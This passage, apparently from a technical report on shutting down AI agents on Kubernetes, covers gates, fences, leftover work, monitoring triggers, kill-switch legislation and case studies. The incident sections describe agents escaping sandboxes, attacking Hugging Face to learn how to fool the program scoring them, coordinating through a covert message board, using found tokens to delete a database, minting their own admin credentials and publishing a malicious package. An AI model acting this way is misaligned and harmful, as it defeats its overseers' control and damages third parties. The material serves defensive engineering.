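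The key has to stay the same when a framework repeats an action. If the framework creates a new key for each attempt, the gate treats the repeat as a new action and allows it. If the key is too general, such as `restart:checkout`, the gate blocks a second restart that the agent may need later in the same run.

Khan mathematically verified a model of the gate's decision logic and found no differences between the model and the actual program over 12 million random operations. Earlier random testing had exposed a serious bug that released a held action when it was resubmitted with the approval flag turned off. The fix prevents this, but the operator still has to make sure the agent can't set the flag itself.

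#### Cost

On a workstation, a check took a median of 53 microseconds when the gate kept its records in memory. A gate that loses its records in a crash could admit the same action twice, so the safer mode writes each decision to disk before replying. Writing to disk raised the median to 7 to 11 milliseconds, depending on load. A version with three copies of the gate had a median of 21.5 milliseconds when message round trips took 10 milliseconds.

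These delays are small compared with a model call or a human approval. In 20 τ-bench tasks, the gate released all 20 legitimate changes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each, while a typical task took more than 30 seconds. With so few tasks, the test could easily have missed rare refusals. Finding every tool that needs a wrapper is a larger burden for an operator than the delays.

#### What the gate can miss

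The repair works only if every tool call passes through the gate, and a tool without a wrapper never contacts it. Khan's solution blocks the tool's network access to everything except the gate, so a forgotten wrapper causes a visible error instead of an unchecked action. On Kubernetes, an operator can get the same result by building the check into the tool gateway and letting only the gateway connect to outside services. Khan's network blocks don't cover shared files or communication between programs on the same machine, which need separate restrictions.

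There is also a short gap between the gate's decision and the tool's action. If the gate releases an action at 12:00:00, the tool stalls, and the operator cancels the run at 12:00:02, the tool may still perform the action at 12:00:05. Khan acknowledges that the gate can't recall an action it has released.

In the reservation example, the gate would check the agent's request to queue the message but not the order the worker places five minutes later. It could check that order only if the worker also contacted the gate and gave the original run's identifier. A more reliable solution is a fence, a check at the receiving system that refuses any action whose authority has been withdrawn.

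### What A2A and MCP cancellation promise

When an agent hands a task to another agent or a remote tool, the operator may have only the protocol's cancel function to stop the task. In A2A (Agent2Agent), a standard for communication between agents, the cancel operation guarantees only an attempt to cancel, according to Zhu and Wang. MCP's cancel operation for long-running tasks changes the task's recorded state, and the change may take time to reach the rest of the system. Neither operation guarantees that the underlying work has stopped.

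A stronger promise would be hard to keep, because the remote system may already have done something it can't undo. How much a cancellation achieves depends on how far the task has got. The remote system can discard a task it hasn't accepted. Once it has accepted the task, messages may be waiting in a queue. A running task may have passed credentials to other programs, and a nearly finished task may complete before the cancellation reaches it.

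An operator who receives the reply "cancelled" therefore still has to find out whether the task can change anything.

### Zhu and Wang's procedure

Zhu and Wang attach a numbered authority to each task and to everything the task starts. Suppose the checkout agent's work runs under authority 7. To stop it:

1. A central ledger retires authority 7 and refuses to issue any new permissions under it. The ledger also fixes the list of systems to check and the list of messages already sent.
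2. Each receiving system installs a fence that refuses actions under authority 7. If a system accepted such an action before its fence was in place, it issues a receipt for it.
3. Each system reports what it still holds under authority 7, including tasks, messages, schedules, credentials and reservations. Every item has to end, have a receipt or move to another valid authority.
4. A coordinator matches each message sent with a record that the recipient accepted it, refused it or let it expire. Without this step, two systems could both correctly report that they hold no work while a message is travelling between them.
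5. The coordinator gives a verdict.

In the reservation example, the worker's order would carry the number 7, and the provider would refuse it at 12:05. This works only if the worker passes the number on and the provider checks it.

If another team also needs the machines, the worker can place the same order under that team's authority. This requires a new authorisation decision, so nobody can keep the agent's work going just by changing its label. If the order originally needed both authorities, that team's alone isn't enough.

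The procedure has three possible verdicts:

- **Stopped:** every system on the list has a fence, and the coordinator has accounted for every item.
- **Not stopped:** the coordinator has found something that can still act, or an action that a system wrongly accepted after installing its fence.
- **Cannot tell:** evidence is missing or contradictory, for example because a provider hasn't replied.

If any item is known to be open, the verdict is "not stopped", even if other evidence is missing. A verdict of "cannot tell" never becomes "stopped" just because a set time has passed. "Stopped" applies only to the systems on the list, and it doesn't mean the agent's earlier changes have been reversed.

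Many outside services offer no way to install a fence or check for unfinished work. For such a service, the verdict may remain "cannot tell", because the service can look the same whether or not it has an action pending. This verdict is still useful, because the operator then knows which service to isolate or investigate.

#### The 17 tests

Zhu and Wang tested a small implementation with 17 cases, all of which ended as they had specified:

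| Situation | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The operator only cancels the task | 2 | The system accepts the late action |
| The ledger retires the authority, but there is no fence | 1 | The system accepts the late action; "not stopped" |
| The ledger retires the authority, and there is a fence | 2 | The fence refuses the late action; "stopped" |
| The same, after a restart or with a process that has outdated records | 2 | The fence refuses the late action; "stopped" |
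| The work moves to another valid authority | 1 | The work continues; "stopped" for the old authority |
| The system accepts two actions before the fence | 1 | Both have receipts; "stopped" |
| A task is open or a message is in transit | 2 | "Not stopped" |
| A fence is missing or a service can't be observed | 2 | "Cannot tell" |
| An action carries only part of the authority it needs | 1 | The system refuses it |
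| Somebody repeats a request, invents a message record or reopens a finished one | 3 | An exact repeat changes nothing; the system refuses the rest |

In the first three rows, which are the most informative, a separate process had scheduled the action before the operator intervened, and presented it only after acknowledging the cancellation. The action still went through after the authority was retired in the ledger, but not once the fence was added, which is good evidence that the fence stopped it.

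The suite is too small and too artificial to show much more. It ran on local files, its "actions" were harmless records, and it included no real queue, cloud provider, or A2A or MCP service. Zhu and Wang also didn't test token revocation or process termination as separate ways to stop the work, so they have only an argument that these fall short. The argument is convincing for a worker with its own credentials, but the tests can't show how often such cases occur or how long it would take to reach a verdict in a real shutdown.

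A separate checking program agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately falsified. This makes a simple programming error less likely, but the same researchers specified both programs, so both could contain the same mistaken assumption about how real services behave.

### Other agents that have read the output

An authority number doesn't show which agents have relied on a mistake. Suppose the checkout agent mistakenly writes in the incident tracker that the payments database needs a restart, and a database agent reads this and restarts the database under its own authority. The verdict on the checkout agent could correctly be "stopped" before the restart.

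*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by recording which agents have read which outputs. When an alert identifies a faulty output, the system uses these records to find every agent that has used it, directly or through another agent. By default, it pauses those agents and holds their queued messages and scheduled actions.

Airlock was tested on a smart-home service in which a planner gave an assistant a faulty schedule. In one set of runs, the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant had started work. Blocking the planner's output at that point stopped none of the 13 remaining faulty lamp commands. Airlock stopped all of them and left an unrelated automation agent running.

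Stopping the assistant's whole team did equally well in those runs. When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, Airlock preserved nine correct answers to users and stopping the team preserved none, while blocking the planner's output preserved all 45. The right response therefore depends on how far the mistake has spread.

Emptying the queues wouldn't have been enough either. Across seven other workflows, Zhan and colleagues found that 76 harmful actions were still preventable when the alert came. Agents had already issued only one of them, and the other 75 would come from work that hadn't run yet.

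Airlock also assumes complete mediation, since it can't trace a message that bypasses its records, and it needs an alert that correctly identifies the faulty output. If an agent receives several inputs and doesn't declare which it used, Airlock assumes it used them all. This is cautious but can pause work that the faulty output didn't affect.

### An inventory for the checkout agent

An operator should prepare a list of possible leftover work before an emergency. The simplest way is for the tool gateway to attach the run's identifier to everything the agent creates. Otherwise, an engineer has to reconstruct the list from audit logs while the work may still be taking effect.

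| Leftover work | How it can still act | How to stop it | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled jobs | A CronJob, a record that creates Jobs on a schedule, starts new pods | Suspend the CronJob and delete its running Jobs | No Jobs or pods from the run remain |
| Sub-agents | They continue under their own identities | Cancel their tasks and block the run at the gateway | The gateway refuses their calls, and they have no other route |
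| Queues | A worker acts on a message later or retries a failed one | Make workers check the run's status before acting | Every message has a recorded outcome |
| Pull requests | Somebody merges the change, and a deployment tool applies it | Close the request and turn off automatic merging | No request is open, and no merged change is waiting for deployment |
| Cloud resources | Machines keep running, keys keep working and reservations go through | Delete each resource or give it a new owner | The provider confirms the state of each resource |

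#### Scheduled jobs

The checkout agent's Role doesn't let it create Jobs, but a tool server acting for it might create them. If those Jobs' pods run under a different service account, the emergency block on new `checkout-agent` pods doesn't affect them. Suspending a CronJob prevents new Jobs but leaves existing ones running. If an engineer later turns the CronJob back on, it may immediately start a Job it missed, so it's better to save a copy of a harmful CronJob and then delete it.

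#### Sub-agents

A sub-agent may have started further agents, so the list has to include them. Credentials that expire without a signal from the parent can limit how long these agents keep access, but they don't cancel work another system has already accepted. If a sub-agent also works for another team, blocking only the checkout run at the gateway lets the other work continue. Every call has to carry its run's identifier so that the gateway can tell the runs apart.

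#### Queues

Emptying a shared queue would delete other teams' messages, and stopping its workers would delay everyone. It is better for each worker to check with the gateway that the run is still active just before it acts. The operator could still stop the run between the check and the action, so the receiving service should have a fence if it supports one. Engineers also need to check the dead-letter queue, because somebody may resend its failed messages days later.

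#### Pull requests

A colleague who reviews the agent's pull request the next morning may not know that an engineer stopped the agent on suspicion of an attack. A required check in the repository can block the merge by failing any pull request from a stopped run. Anyone who wants to keep the change can review it again and submit it under their own name.

#### Cloud resources

A machine that the agent started may have its own cloud role, so denying permissions to the agent's role might not stop the machine. Deleting it could also harm customers if, for example, the agent added machines to handle a surge in traffic and customers now depend on them. The operator can check what runs on those machines, then keep them under a new owner and a new role.

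#### Reaching a verdict

Ten minutes after stopping the checkout agent, an engineer might find that its scheduled jobs are gone, its pull request is closed and the gateway is refusing its sub-agent, but that the message about the 20 machines is still in the queue. The verdict is then "not stopped". The engineer removes the message and confirms that no worker has read it. If the provider can't say whether the reservation is still open, the verdict becomes "cannot tell". It changes to "stopped" only when the provider confirms that it has cancelled the reservation or let it expire.

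## Who or what triggers a shutdown

The shutdown times given so far count from when an engineer runs the script. By then, the checkout agent may have been copying customer records for hours. To shorten that delay, the operator needs a signal that something is wrong and has to decide who or what is allowed to act on it.

### What each signal shows

Podala Narasimha collects signals on the node, at the API server and at the tool gateway, and adds budgets that limit how much an agent may do or spend.

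| Signal | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| System calls on the node | Files, programs and connections that a process in an ordinary container opens | The content of encrypted requests; most activity inside gVisor or Kata |
| API-server audit log | Which account read or changed which object | Work inside a sandbox, cloud API calls, commands sent straight to a kubelet |
| Gateway refusals | Attempts to make forbidden calls | Harmful calls that the rules allow |
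| Budgets | Unusual totals of calls, changes, model tokens or money | Harm that takes only a few calls |

Tetragon and Falco both watch system calls by running small programs inside the node's kernel. Falco has a broad set of rules for events such as an unexpected shell or network connection, and raises an alert when an event matches a rule. Tetragon can also kill the process that made the call.

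Podala Narasimha uses the audit log to compare each agent's requests with its usual ones. The checkout agent normally reads pods and edits one deployment in `prod-payments`, so an attempt to list secrets in another namespace stands out even if the API server refuses it. The comparison needs a history of the agent's requests, which an update to the agent or its model can suddenly make misleading.

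He calls a burst of refusals at the gateway a strong sign of prompt injection, but a badly written rule that refuses legitimate calls can also cause one. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular adds two other signs, sudden jumps in call rate and unusually large data transfers. Large transfers matter most for the customer records, because an agent that copies the records through permitted calls may never trigger a refusal.

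### A rule that protects token files

Podala Narasimha's Tetragon rule against scripts that look for tokens in a sandbox has four main settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Pods the rule covers | Those labelled `agent-sandbox` |
| Kernel function it watches | `security_file_open` |
| Files it protects | Everything under `/var/run/secrets/kubernetes.io` (Kubernetes tokens) and `/var/run/secrets/eks.amazonaws.com` (tokens for Amazon's cloud roles) |
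| Response | `Sigkill`, which sends the KILL signal |

Suppose somebody forgot to turn off token mounting, and a script in an ordinary container tries to open the token:

1. The script makes a system call to open the file.
2. The kernel finds the file and calls its own function `security_file_open` before it gives the script a file handle.
3. Tetragon's program, which is attached to that function, compares the file's path with the two protected directories.
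4. The path matches, so Tetragon sends the KILL signal. The script dies before it can use the handle, and never reads the token.

The kernel reaches step 2 only if the file exists. In a sandbox without a token, the attempt fails earlier and the rule never fires. Podala Narasimha's walkthrough of a malicious script counts the missing token and the kill as two separate layers, but the kill can work only where the first layer has failed. The kill is a useful backstop for a configuration mistake, but it gives no warning when a script searches for a token and finds none.

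The rule can also list the wrong path. On many Linux images, `/var/run` is a link to `/run`, and the kernel may report the file under `/run`, which the rule doesn't list. Microsoft's workload tokens and any token with a custom mount path are in other directories. An operator should mount a dummy token in a test sandbox, try to read it and check that the process is killed.

### Blocking an action and reacting to it

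The kill works here because reading a file takes a second system call after the one that opens it. Deleting a file takes only one call, and a KILL signal sent during that call may arrive too late to prevent the deletion. On kernels that support it, Tetragon can also block the action by making the call fail with an error.

A gateway refusal or an admission policy can trigger a shutdown and also block the action, so that call does no harm. An alert from the audit log comes after the action. If log entries take 20 seconds to reach the program that analyses them and closing the gateway takes one more second, an agent making 10 calls a second can make 210 calls before the gateway closes.

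Blocking is better where it's possible, but somebody has to write the rule in advance, and the harm has to be detectable from a single call. Such a rule would miss the 68 small refunds on one order. A limit on the total refunded would stop them, but only after the first few had gone through.

### Human, automatic and mixed triggers

The table compares four ways to get from an alert to a shutdown. All the times are assumptions except the 30-minute figure, which comes from OpenAI's procedure.

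| Trigger | Time to stop | Calls in that time | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program stops the agent | 1 second | 10 | The agent stays down until somebody restores it |
| A person decides | 5 minutes | 3,000 | An interruption for the person |
| The agent runs while a person checks, and stops after 30 minutes by default | Up to 30 minutes | 18,000 | None, if the person answers in time |
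| The agent pauses while a person checks | 1 second | 10 | A pause of a few minutes |

According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI changed its procedure after its agents broke into Hugging Face. A monitor reads the model's written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Thirty minutes is a reasonable time to check when there is a day's warning, but far too long when an agent is about to delete a database. OpenAI says it is working on fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

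People also get worse at responding as false alarms accumulate. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Amazon's Eric Brandwine compares this to an emergency room nurse who responds to every alarm when new, but to fewer after weeks of false ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a sepsis prediction tool that missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and flooded doctors with false alerts.

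An attacker can set off automatic triggers on purpose. Anyone who can write a line in checkout's logs might provoke the agent into making a series of forbidden calls and so trigger its shutdown in the middle of an outage.

For the checkout agent, pausing first and asking a person afterwards looks best, provided the pause is easy to undo. The gateway can hold the agent's calls and release them a few minutes later. Deleting the pod is much harder to undo, so it should usually wait for a person's approval.

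### How many stops are false

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with 20 sessions a day, and one session in 100,000 is dangerous. An automatic detector stops 90% of dangerous sessions and, by mistake, 0.1% of harmless ones. Over 30 days:

- Of 600,000 sessions, 6 are dangerous, and the detector stops 5.4 of them on average.
- Almost 600,000 sessions are harmless, and the detector stops about 600 of them.

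There are about 111 false stops for each real one. An engineer who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99% of the time but let every attack continue. A detector with a tenth of the false alarms would still cause 60 false stops a month, or 11 for each real one.

Requiring two detectors to agree would greatly reduce false stops if their errors were independent. With both detectors at the rates above, false stops would fall to 0.6 a month, and the pair would still catch 4.9 of the 6 dangerous sessions. But the errors are rarely independent. A faulty software release can make hundreds of healthy agents retry failed calls, which raises both their call rates and their refusals. An operator could let one detector pause changes and require both to agree before a full shutdown.

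A 90% detection rate may also be optimistic. Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on 40 simulated attacks, according to Axios, which cites the company's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. The monitor missed 20 of them in all ten runs and caught only 8 every time. The attacks were designed for the test, so the results don't give a miss rate for ordinary faults, but they do show that rerunning the same monitor doesn't help against an attack it always misses.

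### Circuit breakers and budgets

In software, a circuit breaker opens to stop a program from repeating an operation that keeps failing. Podala Narasimha's breaker opens after repeated failed repairs of the same object, after repeated refusals, or when a change doesn't improve the signal that prompted it. It then hands the incident to a person.

Suppose the database behind checkout is down and the agent restarts checkout at 14:07. Ten minutes later, the error rate is as high as before, so the gateway rejects further changes to checkout and alerts the on-call engineer. The agent can still read logs and help with the diagnosis. The broker's limit of one restart every 30 minutes would alone allow 16 useless restarts in eight hours if nobody had to approve them.

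The gateway has to keep the count for each object across all agents and sessions. Otherwise, a new session resets the count to zero, and two agents can take turns restarting the same service. Podala Narasimha gives no thresholds. A breaker that checks after ten minutes will wrongly interrupt a repair that takes twelve, so the operator needs to know how long a successful restart usually takes.

His budgets cover tool calls, changes within a period, model tokens and spending. A gateway can enforce the limits on tool calls and changes immediately. Cloud providers often report costs hours late, so a spending limit based on the bill may take effect long after an agent has started 20 expensive machines. A limit on the number of machines takes effect sooner.

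### Stopping when approval lapses

An operator can require a regular approval signal from a person or a separate program, and have the gateway reject the agent's calls if the signal stops. Some trains work similarly, stopping unless the driver keeps pressing a pedal. Deochake's heartbeat credentials apply the same idea to helper agents, but there the parent agent sends the signal.

If an engineer has to confirm every 30 minutes and the gateway allows two minutes' delay, an unattended agent stops after at most 32 minutes. The agent can make 19,200 calls in that time, so this method is too slow to be the main trigger. The engineer would also have to confirm 16 times in an eight-hour night, and would soon be tempted to automate the confirmations with a script.

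A program can send the signal every few seconds, as long as it first checks that the audit log and the detectors are working. The agent then stops if an attacker disables the monitoring. The drawback is that an ordinary fault in the monitoring also stops it. Sherlock suggests a simpler version, which is to give credentials a fixed end time so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity".

### Who may stop what

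MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, according to Axios. On a Kubernetes cluster, the operator might divide the authority like this:

| Scope | Who may order the stop | What else it interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| One session | The user who started it, or an automatic trigger | Nothing |
| One agent | Any on-call engineer, or an automatic trigger for severe signals | The agent's other tasks |
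| One namespace | The person leading the incident response | Unaffected agents in the namespace |
| Every agent | A named head of operations or security, or a deputy | All agent work, including help with the incident |

Stopping one session isn't enough if an injected instruction is already in the agent's saved notes, because the next session will read it. Stopping every agent makes sense if an attacker has taken over the gateway they share. If the person with authority to order a shutdown doesn't answer within a few minutes, the on-call engineer should be allowed to order it. Restoring an agent should require more authority than stopping it, because a mistaken restart usually does more harm than a mistaken stop.

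IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer gets to decide to shut down an agent that is part of purchased software. The contract should settle this and name a contact who can act at night.

JetStream Security argues that companies hold back on AI partly because they can't stop one system without affecting others. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* reports this claim alongside the launch of JetStream's product for stopping single agents, so JetStream has an obvious interest in making it.

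The same caution applies to figures on how fast companies can withdraw an agent's access. *Global CISO Insights 2026*, from Okta, which sells identity products, reports that 26% of companies revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes and that 55% can do so within hours after a breach. Gravitee (2026) also surveyed companies on agent security, and it promotes its own agent-management platform in the press release for the results. According to IT Brief UK, the research firm Opinion Matters questioned 750 senior technology staff for Gravitee, 500 in the US and 250 in the UK. The percentage of companies that can revoke access "within an hour" means little if it is based on managers' estimates, and a drill that records when the agent's last call was accepted is much better evidence.

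### The AI Kill Switch Act

A government might also order a shutdown. In July 2026, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill for this, the *AI Kill Switch Act*. It would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and used computing power worth more than $100 million to develop it. Most organisations that run agents on Kubernetes don't meet these criteria, but their model providers may.

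Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off individual users and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such steps after a "covered incident" and consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. These incidents include interference with a shutdown instruction, a system hiding its actions from a monitor, loss of control, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

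The sponsors of the kill switch bill argue that nothing currently requires developers to keep a working way to intervene. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu says AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, and Moran says people must keep the ability to control what they build. Supporters add that a reliable way to stop AI would let companies deploy it faster.

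The announcement presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face breach. However, the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The bill may therefore not cover the breach.

The bill was still with the House Committee on Homeland Security on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted it passed before 3 January, when this Congress ends and unfinished bills lapse. Democrats will control the next Congress, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that AI legislation will be hard to pass, partly because President Trump opposes measures that could slow the industry.

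#### Disruption, engineering and local control

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that broader shutdowns cause more collateral disruption. It says officials should find the least disruptive measure that will end the incident and know who has technical control of that measure. The person or organization in control may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. The paper accepts that broader measures may be justified if an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge.

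The bill partly addresses this concern by directing the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the options of slowing a model down or moving dependent work to an earlier version. A company's checkout agent could still stop halfway through a repair if it relies on the affected model, so the company needs a second model or an engineer who can finish the job.

Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business AWS, emphasizes engineering. In his November essay, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’*, he compares a kill switch to a car's emergency brake, which nobody uses as their main protection. He wants an agent to have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer. AWS sells the infrastructure on which companies build such controls, and TechRadar's *'Get the foundation right'* (2026)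 notes that the essay appeared days before AWS's annual conference. His argument still fits the evidence on revocation, since an agent can do a lot in the seconds or minutes before a stop works. Garman keeps the kill switch as a last resort, so he and the sponsors disagree mainly about where to put the effort.

The practitioners quoted in IT Brew doubt that a universal switch is possible. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security compares it to shutting down the internet worldwide. He advises companies to control their own agents and keep other people's out. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert recommends an inventory, a separate identity for each agent workload, and small groups that existing cloud controls can cut off. Both work for security companies that could profit from this approach, but operators can carry it out today. It doesn't help victims of somebody else's agent, who have to rely on that agent's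 operator, its model provider or a government to stop it.

Legal authority wouldn't guarantee a fast stop either. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that US officials couldn't lawfully cut a rogue system's electricity quickly, and that backup power might keep it running anyway. The paper criticises current proposals for focusing on who decides to shut a system down and neglecting how to do it. A narrower bill, the AI INSIGHT Act, would help federal agencies identify, restrict and shut off agents on their own networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

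### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. Killing a pod in the middle of a database repair might not leave the system in a safe state.

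The Act's provision on such a halt doesn't apply yet, although JetStream's announcement claims that the Act "now requires" one. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and the operation of critical infrastructure, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that restarts a shop's checkout service probably belongs to neither group.

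## Agents that act outside the expected channels

The controls described so far assume that the agent uses the identity its operator gave it and the routes its operator knows. An expected channel is a route to the outside that the operators know about and control, such as the checkout agent's connections to the tool gateway, the API server and the model. An agent that has found somebody else's password, or can reach the internet through a server that nobody considered an exit, can keep operating even after an engineer closes every expected channel.

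The best-documented case began in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access but, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in an internal server that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production workers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a Kubernetes cluster. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), lists only five affected customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests.

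OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | One team saw this, but in early July the leaders of incident response still didn't know about the messages |
| 27 June | Scanning inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to a test and let the test continue |
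| 5 July | Agents had taken over the package server | Staff took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual requests linked to the package server | Staff stopped the tests and, on 20 July, connected them to the breach |

The agents reached the internet again on 8 July, 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. At 10 calls a second, the checkout agent could make about 9.5 million calls in 11 days. The 36,000 calls that a one-hour token allows after revocation are a minor problem by comparison.

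### Credentials the agent finds

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small maker of car rental software. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent had run into a credential problem during a routine task, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the database and its backups at the hosting provider, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds. Railway later recovered the data and changed the interface to delay such deletions.

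Nobody could have triggered a kill switch in nine seconds. Revoking the agent's own credentials beforehand wouldn't have helped either, because the agent didn't use them. Crane wrote that the token was created to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions. A token limited to managing domains would have prevented the loss, and backups under a separate account would have made it much less serious.

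The agents in the July breach also found credentials outside their operator's systems. According to OpenAI, on 10 July one agent found 14 working tokens belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. OpenAI had not issued these tokens and couldn't revoke them.

If an agent finds a credential it wasn't given, network restrictions help if they block the service that accepts it. A proxy that replaces any key in a request with the operator's own, as Docker's does, also helps. Short lifetimes for the agent's own tokens don't help, and neither does a credential proxy that the agent can bypass. Before starting an agent, operators can also search for secrets in the files, environment variables and volumes it will be able to reach.

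OpenAI is also adding decoys, which set off an alarm when something touches them. For the checkout agent, a decoy could be a fake database password in a configuration file. The agent has no reason to use that password, so any attempt is a strong sign that something is wrong. However, an agent that finds a real password first may never touch the decoy.

Some of the credentials an agent finds let it create more. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model recovered a signing key that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials. Revoking the earlier agents' tokens would not have prevented this. An operator who suspects that an agent has read a signing key has to replace the key and make every service reject the old one.

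On the same day, the agents also gained administrator rights over a managed Kubernetes cluster at OpenAI and read 956 secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. This is a good reason to keep the kill switch's credentials outside the cluster.

### Allowed services that become outlets

On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked an agent's direct connection to the internet. But the agents were allowed to connect to the package server, which had more network access than they did. An egress policy on an agent's pod controls only the pod's connection to a service, not the connections that service then makes. OpenAI calls this indirect reach "transitive access".

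Repairing the known flaw protected OpenAI only briefly. The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, with the vulnerable functions blocked and the agents' shared credential removed. Less than 48 hours later, agents reached the internet through the server again.

A second network policy on the service is more useful here than a tool gateway or a separate kernel. The gateway doesn't help if the agent can connect to the service directly, and the separate kernel protects the node but leaves permitted connections open. Suppose the checkout agent's scripts need a package mirror. The operator can block the mirror from opening outside connections and have a separate program, which agents can't reach, fill it with approved packages. An agent that takes over the mirror then still can't use it to connect to the outside.

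OpenAI made similar changes after the breach. It removed the package server from the research environment, required every workload there to run in a small virtual machine, and began enforcing network limits at the sandbox and across the cluster. It also bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, directly or through other systems, except for a cached service that some tasks need.

To find such outlets, an operator can list every service an agent may contact and everything each of those services may contact. The list should include name servers, log collectors and internal caches. It will cover only known connections, so the operator should also test connections from inside each service.

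### Messages between agents

The July agents were supposed to work alone, each in its own sandbox. They could write to the package server as well as read from it, and they used it as a message board. OpenAI had given them a shared credential for the server, so the first version of the board, in May, required no break-in.

Two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist examined the July board during six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had unintentionally been given tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they looked for a way to fool the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that program worked.

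Agents used the board to do things that none could have done alone. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help others. During the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in.

Stopping one agent achieves little here, because the others keep what it has found and new agents can read it later. Some agents had arranged for information to reach the board after they stopped running. Limits on individual agents are also weak. The messages and pieces of files made up about 1.2 million entries, or about 1,000 per agent, which over five days is fewer than ten an hour from each. The total for the whole server would have looked far more suspicious, and the server failed under the load in early July, when an earlier group of agents was using it.

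Giving agents read-only access to shared services removes the simplest medium. Where agents have to write, each should have its own credential and its own storage, which other agents can't read. Airlock's records don't cover an unsanctioned medium, but an operator who discovers one can use that medium's access log to find every agent that has read from it.

The operator also needs a way to stop a group of agents at once. OpenAI is developing tools to halt tests by type of workload, agent or task. On Kubernetes, giving every pod in an experiment the same label would let the kill switch select them together.

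The investigation didn't examine OpenAI's safeguards or response, and OpenAI could remove non-public information. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the records, and warn that they may have missed some of its errors.

### Footholds on other people's systems

An agent that can run code on somebody else's machine no longer depends entirely on its own pod. The July agents launched part of the attack from an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public. Modal confirmed that its platform was not compromised. The agents also stored data and stolen credentials in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI doesn't name.

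Deleting or quarantining a pod, or powering off its node, has no effect on such a machine. If the agent directs the machine step by step, stopping the agent stops the instructions. Code that runs by itself continues, like the leftover work described earlier, but here the operator has no right to delete it, and a fence helps only if the other party installs one.

An agent can get a foothold without breaking into anything. OpenAI describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside network providers. The institute considered this unsanctioned, because the accounts were real and the task didn't require them. Someone had to stop the agent and also remove the resulting infrastructure.

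Published software is particularly hard to take back. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. It ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company whose credentials it collected. Even if Anthropic had stopped the agent immediately after the upload, other people's computers could still have installed the package.

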